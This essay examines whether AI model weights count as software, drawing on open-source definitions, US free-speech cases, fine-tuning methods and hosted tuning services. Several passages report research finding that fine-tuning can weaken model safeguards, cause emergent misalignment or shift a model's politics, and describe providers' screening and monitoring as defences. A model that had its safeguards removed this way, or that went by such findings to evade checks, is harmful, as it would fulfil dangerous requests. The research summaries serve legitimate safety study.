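Weights have a good claim to be the preferred form for modifying a model. People who adapt a model usually start from its weights and train it further. Few would go back to the original training data even if they had it, because repeating pre-training would cost far more. Developers also build on weights they already have, as Mistral did with Large 4. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, once leaned towards this view. *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a thread on its forum, quotes the OSI's conclusion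 from when it was drafting a definition for AI, that data is essential for studying a system but is not the preferred form for modifying it.

The person who started the thread disagreed, comparing fine-tuning to adjusting a browser's settings. This person argued that developers prefer to modify the data as well, since they filter it and remove duplicates in various ways to see which version gives the best model. Another participant compared releasing weights to giving someone a compiled program without the source code and saying that they are free to edit the bytes. In a straw poll of only 15 people, 13 chose data as the form in which a practitioner would modify a model, and two chose weights.

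Weights are like a compiled program in that nobody can read them the way programmers read source code. Aravantinos and Diehl show why this matters for safety. Engineers who write conventional safety-critical software link each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it, typically by putting a comment with the requirement's number above a function. Code without a requirement may be unnecessary or may do something unwanted. Engineers can't annotate individual weights this way, so Aravantinos and Diehl suggest linking requirements to the training data, the architecture and the training settings instead. They add that people typically can't understand a finished network without looking at the changes that led to it.

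Weights are less like compiled code when it comes to editing. Programmers edit compiled code only as a last resort, but fine-tuning is a normal way to adapt a model, because a training algorithm can adjust numbers that no person can interpret. Still, people who fine-tune a model usually choose examples and settings and let the algorithm calculate the new weights, rather than editing them by hand. They prefer to edit a small dataset of their own, which they then use to further train weights that somebody else produced.

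The preferred form also depends on the change someone wants to make. A law firm that wants a model to draft contracts in its house style needs the weights and some sample contracts. If the firm wants a model that has learned nothing from a certain newspaper, fine-tuning can't provide that, because the newspaper's articles have already influenced the weights. Someone would have to remove the articles from the training data and train a new model, which the firm probably couldn't afford even if it had all the data.

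Under version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative eventually adopted, the preferred form for modifying a system must include both the weights and other parameters and "data information", along with the complete code for training and running the system. Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must list all the public data and all the data that others could obtain from third parties, and say where to get them. If the developer can't share some of the data, it may describe them instead. The same standard applies to weights on their own, so "open source weights" must come with the data information and code used to produce them.

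The definition requires the finished weights as well as the means of producing them, which makes sense because few people could afford to repeat the training. By contrast, a programmer who has ordinary source code can usually do without the compiled file, because she can easily compile it again.

The Open Source Initiative restated its position in September 2026, when many businesses were publicly supporting open-weight models. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) accepts that people can run such models where they like and fine-tune them on their own data. But it argues that they can modify the models only within limits, and can't fully study them without the training code and information about the data. An explanatory page from the organisation goes further and says that open weights limit outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning". But how deeply fine-tuning can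 change a model has to be tested, and can't be inferred from the absence of the training data.

### Weights and free speech

In the United States, the difference between source code and object code also affects whether the government may restrict the publication of weights. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts have held that source code can be speech. In 2024, after reports that the Commerce Department might impose export controls on some AI systems, civil-society organisations and academics warned that controls on publishing weights could raise First Amendment problems. Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights serve primarily as instructions to machines.

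His argument rests on a 1990s case. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He needed the State Department's permission to share the source code and a paper describing the algorithm. The department refused both, and Bernstein sued. The district court held that source code is as expressive as mathematical or musical notation. It even suggested that object code is protected language, because it still contains the text of the source program.

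The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, but it limited its decision to source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and write it for people to analyse as well as for computers to run. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, since anyone could easily turn it into working encryption software. The court replied that expressive code doesn't lose protection because it also has a function. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the State Department settled before the court reached a new decision. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

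In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment applied to the source code of a program for decoding protected DVDs. But it upheld an order against distributing the code because it found that the order was content-neutral and affected speech only incidentally.

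Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to show that the reasoning in *Junger* needs a limit. Giving someone a new kind of padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, but this doesn't make the padlock speech, since everything conveys information about itself. Rozenshtein therefore proposes that code is speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. Someone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the source code of a small model, but even an expert can't tell what its weights mean by reading them. He compares weights to object code, which programmers rarely read to find out how a program works. He says that courts have wisely not repeated the district court's view that object code is protected.

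One could reply that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings, which are also hard to interpret by eye. Rozenshtein answers that even if scientific data are protected, people mainly use weights as part of the instructions that make a computer do something. Because the classification has legal consequences, a publisher who wants weights protected has a reason to call them data, and a government that wants to restrict them has a reason to call them instructions.

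Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game could violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. If someone published weights mainly to protest regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win if the restriction served an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and limited no more speech than necessary.

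A more recent ruling is slightly more favorable to researchers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit about computer files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It upheld the dismissal of the case because the publishers had not given enough facts about their files to show that the First Amendment covered them.

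This test depends partly on what people do with the code, so it might treat two similar releases of weights differently. A researcher who posts a small model's weights for colleagues to analyse could point to an expressive use, while a company that posts weights only for customers to run might have none. The law could still change, because Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to be covered. The docket, U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26-184* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response in September.

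### Consequences for Moor's first condition

If a network is a program, as the UK Supreme Court held, it meets Moor's first condition. Strictly, the program is the weights and the architecture together. But we can treat a processor and an inference engine that already contains the architecture as one computer, just as a Lisp programmer can treat the processor and the interpreter as one. The weights alone are a program for that computer.

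Weights can meet the first condition even if nobody can change them. Bird & Bird's *AI Is Just a Computer Program After All* reports that the Court of Appeal relied on earlier case law that code can be a program whether it is alterable or fixed permanently in a memory chip. IPPT's notes attribute a similar view to the Supreme Court, even for weights that a manufacturer has frozen into a circuit. By Moor's definition, weights that nobody could change would be a program and also hardware for everyone, including the developer.

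If weights are data, they are not software for anyone, even the engineers who train them. Read literally, Moor's definition would make them hardware for those engineers, the same odd result as with a letter stored on a laptop. It seems better to apply the definition to the inference engine with the weights loaded, since everyone agrees that the engine is a program. But Moor requires that the person be able to change the program's instructions, which on the data view are all in the engine. Someone who runs an open-weight model on an engine whose source code she can edit meets this requirement. A customer of a fine-tuning service does not, because she can get the provider's program to use different numbers but can't change its instructions.

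The control code view has the same consequences if we require a program to come from programming. Moor never required this, and without that requirement, weights that an engine follows step by step can be a program.

Moor's first condition doesn't depend on whether weights are more like source code or object code, because a program can take either form. The distinction matters more for the other condition, that the person can change the program. Compiled code is hard to change largely because it is hard to read. Weights are even harder to read, but people with the right data and equipment can change them without reading them.

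## What it takes to be able to change a model's weights

By Moor's definition, a program is software for someone only if that person can change it. People change a model's weights in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and in their effect on the model.

### Ways of changing weights

**Full fine-tuning** continues training a finished model on new examples and adjusts all of its weights. **Adapter training** adjusts only a small set of weights added to the model. Neither method needs many examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) changed the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers.

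**Merging** combines two models with the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. It needs no training data, but it can fail because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, in the three-neuron network for XOR, one neuron computes OR, another computes AND, and the third subtracts the AND result from the OR result. Swapping the first two neurons, along with their connections to the third, changes the numbers in the file, but the network still computes XOR. Averaging the old and new files gives two identical neurons, each with a threshold of 1, and their connections to the third neuron become (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that avoid this by first matching up the neurons of the two models.

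Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the file without changing what the network does, much like renaming a variable in source code. If such changes were enough for Moor's definition, anyone who could open and save the file would count as able to change the weights. It seems better to count only changes that affect the model's behaviour.

**Lowering numerical precision**, or quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.66 becomes 0.7. People quantize a model to save memory and hope that it will behave as before, but quantization alters nearly every number in the file and may change the model's behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that models are less safe at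 two bits per weight than at four or eight.

Prompts and system messages don't change a model's weights. A system message is text that a deployer places before the user's messages to give the model a role or rules. The engine passes this text through the same layers as the user's question, so the network computes the same function on a longer input. If the deployer deletes the system message, the model answers the next request as it would have before the message was added.

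However, prompts can produce some of the effects of fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples into a system message for the original GPT-4.1 and compared its answers with those of a version they had fine-tuned on the whole set. Both models' answers shifted in the same direction, but the fine-tuned version's shifted further.

A deployer who can write a system message but can't change the weights may still have some software. If we treat the processor, the engine and the weights together as the computer, then the system message is a set of instructions for that computer, and the deployer can rewrite it. Models may not follow such instructions reliably enough to satisfy Moor's requirement of an effective procedure. Even if they do, only the message is software for the deployer, and the weights are still hardware.

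### The mathematics of adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes these matrices and learns a correction to each one. *S-LoRA* (2023), which deals with running thousands of adapters at once, gives the formula as

W′ = W + AB

Here W is an original matrix with h rows and d columns, A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than h or d.

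Suppose W has three rows and three columns, and the adapter has rank 1. Training might produce a column A = (1, 2, 0) and a row B = (0.1, 0, −0.3). The first row of AB is then (0.1, 0, −0.3), the second is twice that, (0.2, 0, −0.6), and the third is all zeros. Six trained numbers determine all nine entries of the correction, but every row has to be a multiple of B. No adapter of rank 1 could add 0.1 to each number on the diagonal of W and leave the others unchanged, because that correction has rank 3.

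For a square matrix with D rows, an adapter of rank r reduces the count of trained numbers from D² to 2Dr, as *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) explains. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. The reduction can be larger for a whole model, since engineers may adapt only some of its matrices. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports training 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning and using a third of the memory. The results were as good as those of full fine-tuning or better on the four models tested.

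### Whether an adapter changes the original program

A person can train an adapter without altering the original file. The engine can compute the original result, xW, and the adapter's contribution, xAB, and add them. Deleting the adapter restores the original model. One could therefore say the person has written a second program that runs beside the first.

But she can also add AB to W once and save the sum, as the method's inventors suggested. The saved file is the same size as before but contains different numbers, and there is no separate adapter. Apart from rounding, both methods give the same answers, because x(W + AB) = xW + xAB, so whether she has changed the program shouldn't depend on when the machine does the addition.

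We can therefore test other additions by asking whether someone could merge them into the existing weights. A filter that rewrites a model's finished answers generally can't be merged, so adding one doesn't change the weights. The same is true of some older kinds of adapter, which insert extra layers that can't be combined with the existing matrices. Low-rank adapters can be merged, so I would count training one as changing the weights of the trainer's copy, but not anyone else's.

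A more general objection is that any change to the weights produces a different model, so nobody ever changes a model. Rapaport, in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, reasons similarly about Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that mathematicians use to study computation. He classes a Turing machine's table of rules as hardware under Moor's definition, because altering the table would produce a different Turing machine. But weights don't define the computer that runs them in the way the table defines a Turing machine. If the objection held for weights, it would also hold for every program, and nothing would be software.

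### The gap between running and changing

A machine that can run a model may be far too small to fine-tune it. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and running it requires little more than that. Full fine-tuning with Adam, a very common training algorithm, typically takes about 16 bytes per weight:

- two bytes for the weight itself
- two for the slope of the error with respect to that weight
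- four for a more precise copy of the weight
- eight for two running averages, one of past slopes and one of their squares

Training uses the precise copy because each step changes the weights by only a tiny amount. In one common two-byte format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 would leave it at 1 after rounding.

Adapter training avoids most of this memory use, because only the added weights need slopes, precise copies and averages. An adapter 0.39% the size of the model has about 31 million weights, which take up half a gigabyte at 16 bytes each. The original weights still have to be in memory, but quantization can shrink them.

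| Task, for a model with 8 billion weights | Approximate memory |
|---|---|
| Running the model at two bytes per weight | 16 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB |
| Adapter training, original weights at two bytes each | 16.5 GB |
| Adapter training, original weights at four bits each | 4.5 GB |

These figures don't include the network's intermediate results, which take up more memory when the texts are longer or the engine processes more of them at once.

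Fraser and colleagues trained adapters for a model with 7 billion weights on an A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 GB of memory, after reducing the original weights to four bits each. Ordinary full fine-tuning of a model that size would not have fitted on the chip. They add that small open models are relatively easy to adapt even on consumer hardware. Large models are harder to adapt. By the same arithmetic, Mistral Large 4 needs about 2 terabytes of memory to run and 16 terabytes for full fine-tuning, the combined memory of 200 80-gigabyte A100s.

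Memory therefore affects both whether a person can make changes and which ones. With a 24 GB graphics card, she could train an adapter for the 8-billion-weight model but couldn't make corrections that require full fine-tuning.

### Four senses of "can"

To change a model's weights, a person needs the file, a machine with enough memory, and the skill to set up the training. She may also need legal permission. Moor's "can" may cover all four, but people often have only some of them.

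Suppose a translation firm has downloaded an open-weight model and adapts it every month, until the firm's only engineer resigns. The firm still has the file, the machine and permission to change the weights, but nobody there knows how to train a model, so the weights are now hardware for the firm rather than software. The firm's copy isn't software for the engineer either, because she no longer has access to it. She and the firm could change it together, but neither can do so alone.

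The firm's inability is less serious than that of a hosted model's customer, who lacks the file. The firm can advertise for a new engineer and might have one within a month, but hiring engineers wouldn't help the customer, because they would have no file to work on.

Now suppose that the engineer stays, but the firm's licence allows it to run the model and forbids modification. She could start a training run tonight and it would work, but the firm's lawyer, planning next year's products, will treat the weights as fixed. Both attitudes make sense, but using "can" for both ability and permission causes problems. If "can" requires permission, then anyone who breaks the licence does something she can't do. A security analyst who reasoned this way would also overlook thieves, who have no permission but may well have everything else they need to change the weights.

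It is clearer to say that the engineer is able to change the weights but is not permitted to. The locked games console is different because its signature check prevents an altered game from running, even if the owner is willing to risk the consequences.

The third case is a dentist who has never written a program. She downloads the same model, under a licence that allows changes, and pays a specialist to adapt it to her patients' questions. If the specialist refuses, she can take her copy of the weights to another one. The driver who needed a dealer to reprogram his fuel injection also relied on someone else, but if only the manufacturer can edit that program, he has no alternative when the manufacturer refuses. It seems right to say that the dentist can change the weights, just as we say that a homeowner can move a wall even if she would hire a builder to do it.

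If she asks an AI agent to write the training script, rent a machine and run the job, she needs even less skill. She still has to say what she wants changed and check whether she got it. Checking is harder than it sounds, because fine-tuning often also changes the model in ways nobody intended.

### Arbitrary and intended changes

Anyone who can write to a model's weight file can overwrite numbers at random, but changing the model in a particular way is much harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, but that knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially alter once a model has absorbed it.

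Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it fulfill more unsafe requests. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general collections of questions and answers, each with 14,624 pairs and none about safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, including requests for help with crimes. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more requests than the original. The results also varied with the random seed used in training. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, though some of that spread may come from randomness in the answers themselves.

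To test whether the training process itself caused the harm, the researchers had Llama answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. The resulting versions were much less harmful than those trained on human-written answers, and one was even slightly safer than the original model after the first pass through the data. This suggests that new content causes most of the harm, which is a problem for anyone adapting a model, since they usually do it to add new content.

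The experiments by Graham and colleagues produced more specific side effects. One dataset had 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose from a right-leaning point of view, without mentioning parties or politicians. After training on it, GPT-4.1 also moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Another dataset had 100 answers about music that favoured country. After training on that one, the average extremity score on 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views rose from 0.09 to 0.65. A judge model scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

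The researchers had chosen the music answers to fit a conservative persona, so an ordinary set of country recommendations might have a smaller effect. But the broader pattern also appeared in tests that didn't use a model as the judge. Scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a customer who checked only the model's competence would not have noticed the change.

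Researchers have found a more dramatic effect, called emergent misalignment, when the narrow training data are harmful. For example, models trained to write insecure code also misbehave on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this happens across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-1 adapter, which has only 8,192 numbers for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already in the model, while others point to the intent implied by the data or to features of the training process.

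Skilled trainers can avoid much of this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined copies of models saved during training and found that the models mastered the target task before they became misaligned, so a trainer who stops in time can teach the task without causing the misalignment. Without such copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers instead cut the step size to 3% of its earlier value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the task. It may also be possible to repair a model that is already misaligned, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions several ways to realign one quickly. But a trainer has to notice the problem first, and may not think to test a model's politics after teaching it about music.

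Programmers also break things by accident, but that doesn't mean they can't change their programs. However, a programmer can often confine a change to one function and look up which other parts of the program use it. Someone training a model has no similar list of what each weight affects, because many of the weights that help the model answer questions about economics also help it answer questions about crime.

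### A matter of degree

The example of the toddler at the keyboard suggests that being able to change a program requires some control over the result. Requiring complete control would be too strict, because hardly any program would then be software for anyone. The sensible standard is somewhere between none and complete control, which is a reason to treat the ability as a matter of degree.

*Physical Programmability*, a philosophical article on what makes a machine programmable, defines programmability as the degree to which someone can reconfigure a machine's selected operations in a controlled way. One of its examples is COLOSSUS, a British codebreaking machine from the Second World War. The historians Haigh and Priestley hold that COLOSSUS executed a program but wasn't programmable, because its users could not fundamentally alter the sequence of operations. The word "fundamentally" allows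 for smaller alterations, and so for machines that are programmable to some extent.

The article also raises the worry that nobody programs a machine-learning system, since people don't determine in advance what it will do. Fine-tuning is an intermediate case, because the trainer chooses the examples and settings, the algorithm computes the weights, and the trainer gets more or less what she wanted.

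The drawback of treating the distinction between software and hardware as a matter of degree is that people often need a yes or a no. A hospital with a faulty model has to decide whether to correct it or replace it, and it doesn't help to hear that the weights are software to degree 0.6. But the hospital can get a definite answer by asking whether it can make a particular correction within its budget and without unacceptable side effects. The answer may differ from one correction to another. The law firm could teach a model its house style but couldn't afford to remove a newspaper's influence, so for that firm the weights are software with respect to the style and hardware with respect to the newspaper.

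The right threshold also depends on the purpose of the change. A hospital cares about side effects, but someone who wants a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may not mind if its views on economics also shift. An attacker who ignores side effects can therefore find the same weights easier to change than a deployer who has the same equipment but must avoid them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so training a model to resist tampering can at best make tampering sufficiently burdensome.

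Access to a model's weights is closer to all or nothing than cost and control, which vary by degree. If a model is available only through its provider, a customer cannot lawfully change its weights unless the provider agrees to make the change, however much money or skill the customer has.

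## Fine-tuning a model that stays on the provider's machines

A provider with a fine-tuning service offers to change a model's weights for its customers. The customer never has the weights, so whether they are software for her depends on how much of the fine-tuning process she controls.

### From the upload to the tuned model

Suppose an insurer wants OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to sort policyholders' letters into claims, complaints and cancellations. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the insurer needs a file of at least 10 examples and should start with about 50. Each example pairs a letter with the correct label. The insurer's staff choose every word of the file and then upload it, so OpenAI also has a copy.

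OpenAI's moderation system screens the file and rejects it if too many examples violate OpenAI's usage policies. The customer doesn't always learn which examples caused the problem. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the system rejected a file for several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models after accepting it for GPT-3.5, even though OpenAI's moderation model flagged none of its entries. Microsoft says in documentation from March 2025 that its service reports the types of harm detected, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for a job that fails at this stage.

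If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, which takes minutes or hours. The insurer chooses the base model and the training method. It can test the model on examples held back from training, and it can use copies saved after each of the last three passes through the data. An earlier copy is useful if the model later began to memorise the examples. None of this lets the insurer see the weights. Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini as well as their two open models, but they put the GPT-4o mini results in an appendix because they could see and control too little of OpenAI's process to compare the models directly.

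OpenAI then tests the trained model. The safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which one, so that she can revise her examples and try again. A job can also fail at this stage because of an internal error. In a customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, training took 47 minutes and the system recorded a new model, but the policy test then ran into such an error. The job failed after three attempts, and the customer couldn't use the model.

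If the model passes, OpenAI stores it and gives the insurer a model name to use in its requests. The insurer then sends each letter to OpenAI's machines, which return a label.

Google's service is similar. Google Cloud stores the tuned model in a region the customer selects, although it may do some of the training elsewhere in the US or EU. Customers can also use reinforcement learning, as Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains. The customer supplies prompts and a reward function, a program that scores answers. Gemini writes several answers to each prompt, the function scores them, and training adjusts an adapter to make high-scoring answers more likely. The insurer could write a function that gives 1 to any reply citing the correct clause of a policy and −1 to any other reply. This function is clearly software for the insurer, since its programmers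 can edit every line, but it also influences weights that nobody at the insurer sees.

### What OpenAI and Google offered in late 2026

| Base model | Kind of tuning | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised | Existing, active customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027; tuned versions stop working on 14 January |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Supervised | Generally available since 20 November 2026 |
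| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Supervised tuning opened as a preview in mid-2026; reinforcement learning through a beta interface |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 2 July 2026 it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on 23 October. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. If the insurer finishes a training job on 5 January, the last day it can start one, it will be able to use the tuned model for nine days. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Its stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires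 a faster timeline. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

Google is still expanding its service. Customers who tune Gemini 3.8 Flash can also save copies during training and continue training a version they have already tuned. Starting with the Gemini 3 generation, requests to a tuned Gemini model cost 1.5 times as much as requests to the base model. But when Google Cloud announced three Gemini 4 models in November 2026, it listed no tuning option for any of them, and OpenAI's guide lists only GPT-4.1 models. Customers therefore seem unable to change the weights of either company's strongest hosted models.

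### Services that hand over the weights

Google also fine-tunes open-weight models from other companies. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and customers can choose between training an adapter and full fine-tuning. If a service lets customers download the adapter, they can add it to the public base weights, run the tuned model on their own machines, train it further or remove the adapter. The weights would then be software for them, even if the service closed.

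Downloading an adapter for a closed model would be much less useful. Each tuned matrix is W + AB, and the customer would have A and B but not W. She could see which parts of the network changed most during training, but she couldn't run the model. The provider would also have a reason to refuse the download, since the dimensions of A and B reveal the dimensions of W. If the provider sent her the merged weights instead, she would have a complete working model. To run the tuned model herself, the customer therefore needs access to the base weights, not just an adapter file.

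*Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a 2024 copy of Google's terms with a Japanese translation, gives a customer the exclusive right to use a Google model she has tuned. That contractual right keeps her competitors from using the model, but it doesn't give her a way to move it to another company's machines.

### Whether the tuned weights are software for the customer

If weights are a program at all, there is a simple argument that the tuned weights are software for the insurer:

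1. The tuned weights are a program that runs on OpenAI's computers.
2. By choosing examples, the insurer can change what this program does in ways it intends.
3. Anyone who can do that to a program can change it.

Moor's definition doesn't require the insurer to own the computer or have a copy of the file. If the premises are true, the tuned weights are software for the insurer relative to OpenAI's computers.

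The second premise is true only of changes that OpenAI allows. If OpenAI trains a model and then blocks it, the customer is in much the same position as the owner of the locked games console, because an altered program exists but the system won't run it. The weights are then hardware for her with respect to that change, though they can still be software with respect to other changes, such as learning to sort letters.

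A customer can also lose the ability to make a change that worked before, even without doing anything differently. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeats an earlier job with the same data, settings and random seed. The first model had passed OpenAI's tests, but the new one failed. A reply says OpenAI has released an update to prevent this from happening again, and that customers may need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

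OpenAI's power to withdraw the base model or delete the tuned one doesn't make the second premise false while the service is open. A tenant who is allowed to repaint a flat can repaint it, even if her lease ends in January. The classification changes when the service closes, though the numbers in OpenAI's file may stay the same throughout. On 5 January 2027 the insurer can still retrain its version of GPT-4.1 mini, so the weights are software for the insurer. From 6 January it can use the model but not retrain it, so the weights are hardware. After 14 January it can't use the model at all.

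tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a tuned model to a fork, a private version of someone else's code that its owner has to update whenever the original changes. The comparison is right about the cost, because moving to a new base model means training and testing again. But a programmer with a fork can keep running the old version for as long as she likes, whereas the customer of a hosted model can't. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asks whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini will have been wasted once OpenAI retires it. Another, in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, runs a live service on tuned models and asks Google whether they will stop working when the base model shuts down, and whether any newer Pro model will be tunable. These customers do keep their training data, which they can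 edit directly and use to tune another model.

The third premise says that bringing about an intended change counts as being able to make it. The insurer doesn't calculate the new weights, but neither do most people who fine-tune a model on their own machines. The more serious difference is that the insurer, unlike the dentist, depends on one company. If OpenAI turns it away, nobody else can lawfully train GPT-4.1 mini for it. So the third premise is plausible only if the insurer can rely on OpenAI to run the job.

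### Whether only the adapter is software

One could say that the insurer has changed only an adapter. The provider's original weights stay the same and still serve other customers. If we treat the processor, the inference engine and the original weights as one computer, the adapter is a program that runs on it. For the insurer, the adapter is then software and the original weights are hardware. This view explains why a tuned model stops working when the provider retires its base model, since the adapter no longer has a computer to run on.

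However, a provider can merge a low-rank adapter into a copy of the original weights, so training one still changes the weights of the tuned version. Google Cloud describes the result of supervised tuning as a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original. A customer may also be unable to tell whether the provider used an adapter. OpenAI says in its guide that it uses the customer's data to update the model's weights, which could mean training an adapter or adjusting all the weights. The insurer would upload the same file and receive the same kind of name in both cases. If only adapters could count as software for the insurer, the classification would depend on an engineering choice that doesn't affect what the insurer can do.

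It seems better to say that the tuned version is software for the insurer, while the original model, which OpenAI's other customers use, is hardware.

### Two imaginary services

If a provider accepts any data and never refuses a job, but tells the customer nothing about how the weights have changed, she can still question the tuned model, compare its answers with the original model's, revise her examples and try again. People who have the complete file work in much the same way, because they can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights. The weights can therefore be software for her even if they are kept secret.

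Having the file would still let her make more kinds of changes, such as merging two versions. She could also examine which layers had changed, and it would be easier to work out why a change failed.

Now suppose she is a contractor who passes the tuned model's address straight to a client, so she can't ask the model questions either. She can alter the model but can't tell whether she has made it better or worse. She has too little control for the weights to be software for her. To have enough, she would need to see how the model behaves, though not the weights themselves.

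In the other imaginary service, an employee of the provider reads every file and approves or rejects the job. Suppose the employee applies published rules, and any customer who follows them gets her model. She may wait longer than she would for an automatic check, but she can rely on the result just as much. So if the weights would be software for her under the automatic service, they are software for her here too.

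Suppose instead that the employee can refuse a job for any reason or none. Even if he has approved every job so far, the customer can only ask for a change and hope. Anyone can write to OpenAI to suggest an improvement to GPT-6.2, and OpenAI might make it, but we wouldn't say that the letter writer can change GPT-6.2. The weights are therefore software for the provider and hardware for the customer. The classification depends on whether she can get the change by meeting conditions she knows, not on whether a person or a machine checks them. An automatic check with secret, changing standards could leave her worse off than an employee with clear rules.

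Real services can combine the two kinds of approval. In *Allowlist request*, a customer asked Google in June 2026 for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was not yet open to everyone. The customer was building a real-time interview tool and had tried everything prompts could do. Until Google agreed, the model was hardware for this customer. Once a provider approves a customer, her routine jobs are more like those under published rules, so the tuned version is software for her with respect to the changes the provider reliably allows.

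### Safeguards and the comparison with release

Since 2023, researchers have found that customers can weaken a model's safeguards through fine-tuning services, sometimes unintentionally. Stanford HAI (2024) warns that no existing remedy is guaranteed to work.

Screening the training data can't be enough, because even harmless examples can make a model less safe, so it matters that OpenAI and Microsoft also test the trained model. But OpenAI's 13 test categories don't cover everything that can go wrong. For example, a model that misreads insurance policies could pass in every category. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well.

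Providers can also monitor a model after customers start using it. In November 2026 Google began letting companies that resell access to Gemini attach an anonymous label for each of their users to requests. Google can then trace a violation to one user and is less likely to act against the reseller's whole project.

A major worry about releasing a model's weights is that other people can use fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. If customers of a fine-tuning service can do the same to a hosted model, the service seems to create the same danger, which could be a reason to govern hosted and released models alike. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) supports part of this argument, pointing out that the risk extends to any model that people can fine-tune, so a policy that only restricts the distribution of weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. He favours controls built into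 the chips that run the models, along with other safeguards, but doesn't conclude that hosted and released models should have the same rules. He also writes that most commercial models offer fine-tuning, but this claim is harder to maintain now that OpenAI is closing its service and Google lists no tuning for its newest models.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that offering fine-tuning as a service differs from releasing the weights because the provider can detect an attack through its service and revoke the attacker's access. It can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights. A provider that hosts the model can also limit how many requests a customer sends, update the safeguards or shut the model down.

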